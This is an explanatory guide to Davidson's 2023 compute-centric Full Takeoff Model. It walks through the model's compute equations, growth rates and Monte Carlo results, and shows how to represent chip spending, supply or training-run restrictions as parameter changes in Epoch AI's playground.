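# How the 2023 compute-centric takeoff model responds to compute restrictions

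## What the model is and which two results it reports

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a computer simulation of AI progress and economic growth. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), designed it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website, called the playground, where anyone can change the model's inputs and see how the predicted dates change. Computing power drives most of what happens in the simulation, so the model is well suited to estimating how many years a restriction on computing power would delay full automation, and whether it would lengthen or shorten the period between the two milestones.

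Davidson released a draft in January 2023, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, and in March GovAI's event page, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, still described it as a "draft paper". Davidson (2023) published the finished results on 27 June in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas.

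The model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Bio Anchors assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates. Davidson's post announcing the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes two main changes: progress depends on research spending, through growth equations from economics, and AI takes over part of the research before it can do all of it.

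### Terms and central values

The model counts computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the physical FLOP used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020, one FLOP counts as ten. Effective compute in the largest training run grows when algorithms improve, when hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, or when spending on the run rises. That spending can rise because the world buys more AI chips, or because a larger fraction of the world's compute, the training share, goes into a single run. The training share has a ceiling, and the room to scale is how far the share is below that ceiling.

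The AGI (artificial general intelligence) training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's central value is 1e36 (10^36) FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) more than the largest training run he cites, which used about 3e24 FLOP, before counting any gains in algorithms (hand calculation). The playground's *Monte Carlo analysis* page instead gives 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

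The effective FLOP gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that performs 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that performs 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% level at 1e32 FLOP. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible because the evidence is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests only about 2 OOMs.

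In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft objects to this way of combining the evidence. The reviewer argues that several of the estimates are lower bounds, and that the largest lower bound is a better guide than an average. If so, the gap is wider than 4 OOMs and the model's baseline transition is probably too short.

Wake-up is the point at which investors and governments grasp AI's economic potential and investment speeds up. In the model, it happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson estimates are worth about $3 trillion a year. The model simplifies wake-up by treating it as a single switch. Astral Codex Ten put the model's wake-up at around 2034 and called that date much too conservative. It suggested that the real process is gradual and had already begun.

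### "Could readily automate" and "has automated"

Full automation is the first year in which AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* defines "readily" to mean that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary engineering and workflow changes within a year if they prioritised them.

In the model, AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. If AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough compute to run one copy, the world would not have reached 50% automation. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones a day to automate email.

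A compute restriction could act through this condition by also reducing the compute available for running copies, but the condition rarely matters in the baseline. Training an AI system takes so much more compute than running it that, on Davidson's central values, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trains the first. The playground's Monte Carlo medians are almost the same, at 2043.2 for AGI and 2043.3 for full automation. A restriction should therefore delay full automation mainly by delaying the training run, unless it reduces the compute for running AI far more than the compute for training it.

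The definition doesn't require anyone to use the AI. Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI's abilities improve, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects on the world grow, and the model leaves out the lag between developing a system and deploying it. In the announcement post, he guessed that the capabilities transition would take about 3 years, and that going from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take about 10, provided that developers manage to align AI with human aims. He expected the second transition to take longer because of ordinary adoption delays, opposition from workers and organisations facing replacement, and caution about handing over decisions. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff if regulation kept AI out of the economy until a far more capable system overcame the barriers.

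A five-year delay in the model therefore means the capability, and the compute to use it at scale, arrive five years later. This delay is not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs or when GDP growth will accelerate.

### The baseline without a restriction

The model's first result is the year of full automation, which is used to measure delay. The second is the transition length, the number of years between the 20% milestone, when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and full automation. Davidson calls this takeoff speed, so a faster takeoff means fewer years. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he estimates it by dividing a distance by a speed. A gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, takes roughly 3 years.

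With Davidson's best guess for every input, the simulation reaches full automation in 2044 after a transition of about 5 years. If AI does none of the research and adds nothing to economic growth, the transition takes about 12 years, so automation shortens it by a factor of roughly 2.5.

Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations to show the uncertainty. For each simulation, they drew every input at random between a conservative and an aggressive value, and they correlated inputs that plausibly go together, such as the growth of spending on hardware research and on software research. Full automation arrives before 2100 in 89% of the simulations.

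| Percentile | Wake-up | 20% automation | Full automation | Transition length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

Each column ranks the simulations separately, so a row does not describe a single scenario. Subtracting the median year of 20% automation from the median year of full automation gives 5.0 years (hand calculation), while the median transition length is 2.9 years. The transition figures also leave out simulations that do not reach full automation by 2100. In a video script about the model, Liu and Writer mistakenly subtract a transition of about 3 years from 2043 to place 20% automation in 2040, but the playground's median for that milestone is 2038.3. The effect of a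 restriction on the transition therefore has to be measured by comparing transition lengths with and without the restriction, not by subtracting median dates.

The Monte Carlo median is shorter than the 5-year best guess for two reasons. First, Davidson redrew any set of inputs which implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, the simulations allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development when the transition begins. One passage of the summary gives 11 years for the 90th percentile, but the summary's results tables and the playground give 12.5.

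For his personal forecast, Davidson adjusted the simulated results by eye to account for sudden jumps in AI ability and practical frictions, neither of which the model represents. His median stayed at 3 years, but the range widened to 0.3 years at the 10th percentile and 20 years at the 90th. The results of a simulated restriction should be compared with the model's output, not these adjusted figures.

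The playground's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median transition of 3.6 years, but the reports section it links to gives 2043.3 and 2.9 years. Neither page explains the mismatch. The most likely cause is that the description kept results from an earlier run, since the model changed during drafting. The reviewer found that the option to make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer was "currently turned off" and urged Davidson to turn it on. Davidson's final summary lists the limit on that trade-off among the inputs that matter most for transition length. Turning the option on would move the dates earlier, toward the reports section's median, but this explanation is a guess because no document ties the 2045 figure to a particular version.

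Davidson writes that including the trade-off in the best-guess run brings full automation forward by about 5 years, which implies that his 2044 date leaves it out. If someone runs the model with the best-guess settings and gets a different date, this input may be the reason.

### What the playground offers

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the playground, which has fields for the model's parameters, graphs of the most important variables and tables summarising the results. Astral Codex Ten counts sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones. A user can start from a preset, such as "best guess" or "conservative", and change values one at a time.

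Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote most of the announcement post's account of the framework, described a run of this kind in the comments. He started from the best-guess preset, lowered the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to 3e29 FLOP, and cut the gap from 4 OOMs to 2. He also raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. This parameter is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In his run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. His changes moved the best-guess date more than fifteen years earlier.

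The site also publishes four ready-made reports, including the Monte Carlo analysis above. Another report repeats that analysis with a median AGI training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, which brings the median date of full automation forward to 2033.7 and shortens the median transition to 1.7 years.

The parameter importance report changes one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. Davidson concludes from it that the AGI training requirement matters most for transition length, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer pointed out that such a test can mislead if an input's importance changes when the others are not at their best guesses. That caution applies to any restriction that changes several inputs at once.

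According to Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* code repository, the timelines analysis compares nine scenarios, which combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive inputs with short, medium and long timelines. None of the four reports simulates a compute restriction, so a user has to enter one by hand.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the playground. A development copy of its pages was online on 31 May 2026, but that does not show whether the public site still works. Epoch AI's introduction says that the team is "actively developing the model", but it is a launch announcement. The repository still carries a "work in progress" notice and has 692 recorded changes. It has no published releases to cite, so a user who reports a run should give its date, the preset and every changed value. Epoch AI has also published GATE, a separate model of AI automation with its own playground,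 and results from that playground are not FTM results.

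## How the model calculates available compute each year

The Full Takeoff Model repeats the same calculation at every timestep, which can be thought of as a year. Each year begins with a stock of chips, a level of algorithmic efficiency and a training share. These give the effective compute in the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can automate. The model then divides the world's workers, equipment and compute among producing goods and services, improving hardware and improving software. As a result, world output, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency all rise, and the next year begins from the new values.

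### The equations for compute

Davidson writes effective compute as a product:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. A continuous rate of 40% multiplies a quantity by e^0.4, or 1.49, each year, which is an annual increase of 49%. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to OOMs per year, so 40% is 0.17 OOMs per year.

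This product treats the world as if it bought all its chips afresh every year. The simulation keeps older chips in use, and an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives the equations for this:

world compute next year = world compute this year + (world output × share of output spent on chips × FLOP per dollar)

physical compute in the largest run = world compute × training share

World compute here means the number of FLOP that all existing chips could perform if they ran non-stop for a year. Multiplying the second line by software efficiency gives effective compute again.

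Each year's chips add to the existing stock, so a change in production affects the total gradually. Davidson estimated the world's compute by assuming that the stock was twice a year's production. In a hand calculation using that ratio, a stock of 100 units grows to 150 in a year. If production halves, the stock grows to 125, which is only a sixth less. If production stops, the stock stays at 100, because the equation as written has no term for chips wearing out. The largest training run could still grow if training used a larger share of the stock or algorithms improved.

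Because the model tracks a stock of chips, hardware progress also takes effect more slowly than software progress. A better chip design raises FLOP per dollar only for chips made afterwards, and the model can include a delay between designing a chip and manufacturing it. Better algorithms run on every existing chip immediately.

Two simplifications matter for anyone modelling a restriction. The stock includes all the world's computing without separating out AI chips, which Davidson calls a weakness. He also treats dollars spent on chips as a count of chips, and FLOP per dollar as the quality of each chip. If a rush of buyers pushed up chip prices, the model would therefore not show this as extra spending.

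### Default growth rates after wake-up

The table shows how fast the four drivers of effective compute grow after wake-up, leaving out the effects of automation.

| Driver | Growth of research input | Returns to research (r) | Resulting growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | n/a | n/a | 22% | Chip spending at 10% of world output |
| Training share | n/a | n/a | 72% | 10% of world compute |
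| FLOP per dollar | 17% | 5.2 | About 26% at first, 88% eventually | Research spending at 1% of world output |
| Software efficiency | 25% | 1.25 | 31% | Physical limits |

Davidson expects buyers to want far more chips after wake-up than factories can make, so the 22% is a guess at how fast the industry could expand. His evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* is indirect. Revenue at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Munitions output in countries fighting the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year, but chips have a much more complicated supply chain. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, it would grow 14% to 35% a year. Davidson narrowed each of these three sets of growth rates to a plausible range for chips and averaged the midpoints. A rate below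 10% or above 40% would surprise him.

The simulation splits the 22% into 3% annual growth in world output and 19% annual growth in the share of that output that goes to chips. Chip production therefore speeds up whenever the economy does.

The report contains values from earlier versions in several places, including the ceiling on chip spending. It gives the ceiling as 10% of world output, but the next line reads "Why 30%?" The 10% figure is consistent with the published summary, in which Davidson caps the largest run at about 1% of world GDP, a tenth of that ceiling. The choice of ceiling rarely affects the results, because the simulation usually reaches AGI before spending gets that high. The ceiling on hardware research also differs, at 3% of world output in the report and 1% in the summary.

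The growth rate of the training share is less clear, because the report gives 110% in one passage and 75% in another. The summary describes growth of about threefold a year, which is a continuous rate of 110%, but puts the rate at 72%, which is roughly a doubling. The rest of the summary fits the lower figure. With 72% for the training share and 40% for FLOP per dollar (explained below), the four drivers add up to 165%, or 0.7 OOMs a year, which is the initial pace Davidson reports. With 110% for the training share, the pace would be 0.9 OOMs a year (hand calculation). It helps to record the playground's preset values for this rate and for the ceilings before changing anything, since a run will use those values.

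The 10% ceiling on the training share could mean, for example, that a developer uses 30% of the world's compute for four months. Davidson considers this somewhat aggressive. He hired Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, to estimate the world's compute. Lohn estimated about 2e28 FLOP a year from separate graphics processors, or 2e29 including the processors in phones and other devices. A tenth of that is 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about 2e24 FLOP, so developers had room to scale up by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude before reaching the ceiling.

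Davidson expected the room to shrink before wake-up. He guessed that by 2030 the cost of the largest run would rise about 400-fold and world compute about fivefold, which would use up roughly 2 OOMs. In its central case, the simulation counts only separate graphics processors, which leaves about 1 OOM in 2030, and then holds the room steady until wake-up. Lohn's figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. By hand calculation, this uncertainty alone means the room could be anywhere from zero to 2 OOMs.

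### Returns to hardware and software research

The model uses the same rule for both kinds of research, taken from semi-endogenous growth theory in economics. Each time cumulative research input, R, doubles, output doubles r times. Output is therefore proportional to R^r, and its growth rate is r times the growth rate of R.

For hardware, Davidson divided past growth in FLOP per dollar by past growth in cumulative research spending. The answer depends on the period:

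| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the last row. When r is 5.2, a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation after cumulative research doubles (hand calculation). The model lowers r steadily as FLOP per dollar approaches its physical limit. If the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away and r is 2, r falls to 1 after 3 orders of magnitude of progress. He found that lowering r made little difference as long as the limit was at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar.

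The 17% growth in hardware research spending is based on comparisons with other research booms. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and research spending at the chip designer NVIDIA grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%.

The software estimate rests on weaker data. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. A dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, which used the number of paper authors to measure research input, found that input in computer vision grew about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on image classification and would probably make slower progress on training AGI, which nobody has done before.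 He says using 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years. The Monte Carlo simulations draw r from a range of 0.8 to 5.

### Why faster hardware spending takes years to show

Annual spending on hardware research grows at 17%, but cumulative research grows more slowly. Decades of earlier research make up most of the cumulative total at wake-up, and a few years of higher spending add little to it. FLOP per dollar therefore grows more slowly than it would if cumulative research grew at 17%. In that case, it would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, a year and double about every nine months.

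A formula shows how long this takes. Suppose annual spending has always grown at a rate a and switches at wake-up to a faster rate b. After t years, cumulative research is growing at

e^(bt) ÷ [1/a + (e^(bt) − 1)/b]

The table applies this with a at 5%, b at 17% and r fixed at 5.2 (hand calculations).

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
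| 0 | 5.0% | 26% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% |
| 15 | 14.3% | 74% |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% |

These values match Davidson's statement that cumulative growth passes 10% only after about eight years. After ten years, the rate of hardware progress has moved only a little more than halfway from its old value to its new one. By the same arithmetic, a cut in research spending would also take years to slow hardware progress fully.

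Davidson thinks the model may exaggerate the lag, because it represents wake-up only as faster growth in spending and leaves out a sudden jump. If annual spending doubled overnight, cumulative research would immediately grow at 10% instead of 5%, and FLOP per dollar at 52% instead of 26% (hand calculation). But he doubts that the field could use that much extra money well at once.

The model also assumes that when many researchers work at the same time, they duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling annual spending produces less than twice the progress. This effect, which economists call "stepping on toes", lengthens the lag between a change in spending and the response. It does not change the long-run forecast, because the historical data then imply a higher r that cancels it out.

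Software efficiency lags much less. Growth in research input was already about 20% a year before wake-up and rises only to 25%, so growth in software efficiency rises from 25% a year to at most 31%.

### How automation speeds up the calculation

The growth rates so far come from human workers and ordinary investment. As AI automates tasks, it adds to the input for software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains this with a simple formula for software research:

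I = L^(1−f) × C^f

I is the research input for the year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Research input depends only on human researchers when f is 0 and only on compute when f is 1. If C rises tenfold while L stays the same, research input rises by a factor of 1.8 when AI has automated a quarter of the tasks, and by a factor of 3.2 when it has automated half (hand calculation).

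In growth rates, the formula becomes

growth of I = (1−f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

Effective compute grows much faster than the number of researchers, so research speeds up as f rises. Better algorithms then make the largest training run more effective, which lets AI automate more tasks, and let the same chips run more copies of AI on the tasks it has already automated. Cheaper hardware and a larger economy also allow larger training runs and more copies of AI.

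Hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, which AI cannot replace. Davidson gives equipment a weight of 0.3 in hardware research and 0.5 in world output, and the remaining weight goes to tasks that people or AI can do. These weights determine when AI contributes more to growth than rising human investment does. If effective compute grows 100% a year and AI has automated a fraction f of tasks, AI contributes f × 100% to the growth of software research input. This exceeds the 25% from human investment once f passes 0.25. For hardware research, AI contributes 0.7 × f × 100%, which exceeds the 17% from human investment at almost the same point. AI contributes only 0.5 × f × 100% to economic growth, so its contribution does not exceed the 22% growth in chip production until it has automated about 45% of tasks.

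In the model, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds a percentage point to the growth of chip production. If automation lifts the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, chip production grows 26% a year instead of 22%. Davidson considers this conservative, because companies would probably direct a disproportionate amount of AI labour to building and running chip factories.

The model calculates f from the size of the largest run. The 20% and 100% levels are set at 1e32 and 1e36 effective FLOP on Davidson's central values. The rest of the curve is filled in so that each OOM unlocks more tasks than the one before, and going from about 1% to 20% takes half as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. That places the 1% level at about 1e30 (hand calculation). Davidson guesses that the early stretch is actually at least as long as the later one. He used a shorter one because, in scenarios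 where AGI is easy to train, a longer one would imply that existing AI could already do far more than it did.

#### Bottlenecks in the full version

If AI has automated half the tasks, the simple formula unrealistically lets research input grow without limit as compute grows, even though people still have to do the other half. The simulation avoids this by using constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production functions. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

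A CES function has a parameter, ρ (rho), that controls how well plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. The simple formula is the special case where ρ is zero. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the scarce tasks a bottleneck. When AI automates a fraction f of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1−f). Adding more AI workers raises it further, up to a maximum of

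1/(1−f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Where output falls within each range depends on how much compute is available to run AI. If the largest training run is smaller, AI can perform fewer tasks, which lowers the whole range.

Equipment sets another limit. Davidson guesses that if AI automated every cognitive task and the world could run unlimited copies but had no additional equipment, GDP would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent of equipment is the physical compute used to run experiments, so a chip shortage can also slow algorithmic progress.

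The model also allocates a share of compute to running AI for software research. After wake-up, this share rises quickly to a ceiling of about 10% in the full report and about 20% in the summary. The ceiling is another preset to note before a run.

#### When the feedback becomes strong

Most of the acceleration comes late. The table gives median doubling times from the Monte Carlo simulations, in years.

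| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Between ten and five years before full automation, hardware and software progress barely speed up. In the final year before it, they double every few months. Davidson cautions that world output grows too fast in the model, which leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

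In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson attributes 0.8 of the 1.3 OOMs of growth a year, averaged over the transition, to algorithms, 0.3 to spending and 0.2 to cheaper computation. Without automation, the default 31% growth in software efficiency would contribute only 0.13 OOMs a year (hand calculation).

The overall speed-up of about 2.5 times varies between scenarios. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, automation shortens the best-guess transition from 14.0 years to 5.0, a factor of 2.8. With long timelines, the transition falls from 63.6 years to 15.7, a factor of 4, but with conservative inputs it falls only from 46.5 to 27.0, a factor of 1.7. The published summary gives 12 years rather than 14.0, so the 14.0 probably comes from an earlier version of the model.

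### A hand calculation of the transition

Without automation, a short calculation can approximate the transition. Effective compute has to grow by the whole effective FLOP gap. The rising training share covers part of that distance, equal to the room to scale, and growth in chips, hardware and software has to cover the rest:

transition length = (gap − room to scale) ÷ (chip growth + hardware growth + software growth)

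The gap and the room are in OOMs, so the growth rates must be in OOMs per year. A gap of 4 OOMs minus room of 1 OOM leaves 3 OOMs. Growth rates of 22%, 40% and 31% add up to 93% a year, or 0.404 OOMs a year. Dividing 3 by 0.404 gives 7.4 years (hand calculation). Davidson rounds the rate to 0.4 OOMs a year and reports about 8 years.

The 22% and 31% are Davidson's defaults, but the 40% for hardware is an inference. He reports that effective compute grows about 0.4 OOMs a year once the training share stops rising, which is a rate of 92%. Subtracting 22% and 31% leaves 39%. Since he rounded the 0.4, the true remainder could be from about 28%, which would make the transition 8.5 years long, to about 51%, which would make it 6.6 years long.

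As a separate check on the inferred rate, the formula for cumulative research gives hardware growth of 26% at wake-up and 55% eight years later, with an average of 40% over those years (hand calculation). The inferred rate is therefore about right for a transition of this length that starts at wake-up. A much longer transition would need a higher rate, because hardware research would have more time to build up.

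The calculation is valid only if the training share reaches its ceiling before the transition ends. At 72% a year, the share uses up its 1 OOM of room to grow in 3.2 years, well within the 7.4 years. This holds whichever of the conflicting growth rates is right, since the share would take 2.1 years at 110%, and 4.3 years if the 72% is really an ordinary annual increase (a continuous rate of 54%).

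At the default rates, the condition holds only if the gap is at least 2.3 times the room (hand calculation). If the gap is 4 OOMs and the room is 2 OOMs, for example, the formula gives 5.0 years, but the training share would need 6.4 years to reach its ceiling. In such cases the training share grows throughout the transition, so the whole gap should be divided by the sum of all four rates, which here gives 4 ÷ 0.72, or 5.6 years.

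The room in the formula is what remains when AI reaches the 20% milestone. Wake-up comes earlier, at 6%, so if a year and a half passes between the two, growth in the training share will already have used about half an OOM. By hand calculation, the transition then takes 8.7 years, or about 8.2 after accounting for the extra time hardware research has had to speed up.

Simulating the best-guess case without automation gives a transition of about 12 years, compared with 7.4 from the formula, because the full model includes the slow build-up of the chip stock and other delays that the formula leaves out. The 7.4 years is therefore a baseline for comparing hand calculations, and getting a date or transition length from the model itself requires running the simulation.

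## Entering a compute restriction as parameter changes

The Full Takeoff Model has no input for policy. To simulate a restriction on compute, a user must identify which driver of effective compute it would slow, then lower that driver's growth rate or ceiling. The table suggests inputs for four kinds of restriction. The restricted values are illustrative, and the growth rates apply after wake-up.

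| Restriction | Input to change | Default | Restricted value | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spending on chips | Growth of the share of world output spent on chips | 19% | 0% | Chip spending grows only as fast as the economy |
| Lower spending on chips | Ceiling on that share | 10% | 2.5% | Limits the largest run to 0.25% of world output, as Bio Anchors does |
| Capped chip supply | Growth of the share of world output spent on chips | 19% | 3% | Chip production grows 6% a year, the pace of chip revenue from 2012 to 2020 |
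| Slower hardware progress | Growth of hardware research spending | 17% | 5% | Research spending does not speed up at wake-up |
| Slower hardware progress | Returns to hardware research (r) | 5.2 | 4.3 | Returns fall to their 2008–2018 level |
| Smaller training runs | Ceiling on the training share | 10% | 1% | Removes the 1 OOM of room to scale in the central case |

In the playground, the parameter for growth in chip spending is "Growth rate fraction GWP compute", where GWP stands for gross world product. The parameter for growth in the training share is "Growth rate fraction compute training".

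Users who run the code directly copy and edit a spreadsheet of inputs, `Task_based_model_inputs`. Only two parameters, `full_automation_requirement` and `flop_gap`, appear in the instructions in Epoch AI's repository, and neither controls the supply of compute. One of the repository's commands runs the model with a single parameter at its conservative, best-guess and aggressive values while holding the others at their best guesses. Putting the restricted value in the conservative column should therefore produce a restricted run and a baseline side by side. For a policy that changes several inputs, it is simpler to run the best-guess case before and after editing the spreadsheet.

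### How the model handles chip prices

The model counts chips in dollars, measures their quality in FLOP per dollar, and ignores price changes. Davidson chose this simplification in the *Takeoff speeds report* because he wanted to estimate how fast the world could make more chips, not how much buyers would pay for them.

A cap on chip supply should enter the model as lower spending, even though actual spending might not fall. Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on chips and a government halves the number that factories can make. If buyers still spend $100 billion, the price of each chip doubles, so industry statistics would show unchanged spending and half the FLOP per dollar. The model should instead use half the spending and unchanged FLOP per dollar, because factories make half as many chips and each performs as well as before. Halving both parameters would cut new compute by a factor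 of four instead of two, or 0.6 OOMs instead of 0.3 (hand calculation).

A restriction on demand, such as a tax on data centres or a limit on spending, matters in the model only if it pushes demand for chips below what factories could supply. If a tax made buyers less eager but factories still sold every chip they could make, chips would become cheaper but their number would stay the same, so the tax would require no change to the model's inputs.

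### Lower spending on chips

A modeller can enter a spending limit that reduces the number of chips sold by lowering either the growth rate of the spending share or its ceiling. Lowering the growth rate takes effect immediately, but lowering the ceiling has no effect until the share reaches it, and the share rarely reaches even the default ceiling before AGI.

At 19% a year, the share doubles in 3.6 years and rises tenfold in 12. In the Monte Carlo results, the median dates of wake-up and full automation are 6.7 years apart, enough time for the share to grow by a factor of about 3.6 (hand calculation). A ceiling much more than 3.6 times the share at wake-up would probably have no effect over that period. If a user lowers the ceiling from 10% to 5% and the dates do not move, the share probably never reached 5%, in which case the run provides no evidence about whether spending limits work.

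The 2.5% ceiling in the table gives roughly the same limit as Bio Anchors, because the largest run can use at most a tenth of the world's compute. By hand calculation, this ceiling takes effect before full automation only if the share at wake-up is above about 0.7%.

Whether the share gets that high depends on which chips the starting figure includes. When Davidson wrote, the whole semiconductor industry had revenue of about $550 billion, or 0.65% of world output. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion, or 0.02% (hand calculations). The starting share in the preset is therefore worth checking before choosing a ceiling.

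### Capped chip supply

A supply cap and a spending limit are both entered as the growth rate of the share of output spent on chips. To make chip production grow at a chosen rate, the user subtracts the 3 percentage points that come from economic growth and enters the remainder.

Davidson's plausible range of 10% to 40% is for a world where people are trying hard to make more chips. A run at 10% therefore represents a chip industry that expands slowly despite strong demand. Modelling a binding restriction will usually require a value below 10%.

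Davidson based his range partly on revenue across the semiconductor industry, which grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2020. He gave these figures the least weight because demand will be much higher after wake-up. Since they reflect demand before wake-up, 6% is a reasonable value for a policy that holds the industry to its ordinary growth rate.

TSMC's faster growth is a better guide to how fast a chipmaker can expand when demand isn't the limit, since it can win customers and hire experts from rivals. Its capital spending grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022. Davidson took this as a sign that higher prices were not the main reason its revenue was rising. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. A shortage of trained staff could therefore slow production even if money and equipment were plentiful.

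The wartime figures are more useful for the top of the range than for a restriction. American munitions output grew by as much as 80% a year during the Second World War, though from a low base. Much of that growth came from refitting existing factories, which Davidson thinks manufacturers could not do for the most advanced chips. He also discounted the 30% annual growth of the AI chip market, because manufacturers probably achieved it by making fewer chips of other kinds rather than by adding capacity.

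His estimate from factory construction assumes that staff at each existing factory can help set up another while training people to work there, which he considers aggressive. Construction time would also delay the effect of a restriction. If governments banned new chip factories, production would keep growing for a few years as factories already under construction opened. Lowering the growth rate in the playground takes effect without this lag.

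#### Freezing output

A cap on annual production is much weaker than a cap on the number of chips in use. Suppose the world's stock equals two years of production, as Davidson assumes, and production then stays constant. Ten years later, factories have added another ten years' worth of chips, so the stock has grown from 2 units to 12, or sixfold. If production grows at a rate g instead, the stock after t years is larger than the original stock by a factor of

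[2 + (e^(gt) − 1)/g] ÷ 2

With g at 22%, the chip stock grows about nineteenfold in ten years. Freezing the production rate would therefore leave the stock smaller by a factor of 3.2, or about 0.5 OOMs, at the end of that period. Stopping production altogether would leave it 1.3 OOMs smaller. The table shows results for other growth rates, calculated by hand from the same formula, assuming that no chips are retired and chip quality stays constant.

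| Growth of chip production | Growth of the stock in ten years | Difference from the default |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68-fold | +0.55 OOMs |
| 22% | 19-fold | 0 |
| 10% | 9.6-fold | −0.30 OOMs |
| 6% | 7.9-fold | −0.39 OOMs |
| 0% | 6-fold | −0.51 OOMs |

The stock after ten years differs by 0.85 OOMs between the 10% and 40% ends of Davidson's range. Uncertainty about how fast chip production would grow without a restriction is therefore larger than the effect of freezing production at the default rate. Comparing a supply-cap run with only the 22% baseline would hide this uncertainty, so it makes sense to repeat the run with baselines of 10% and 40%.

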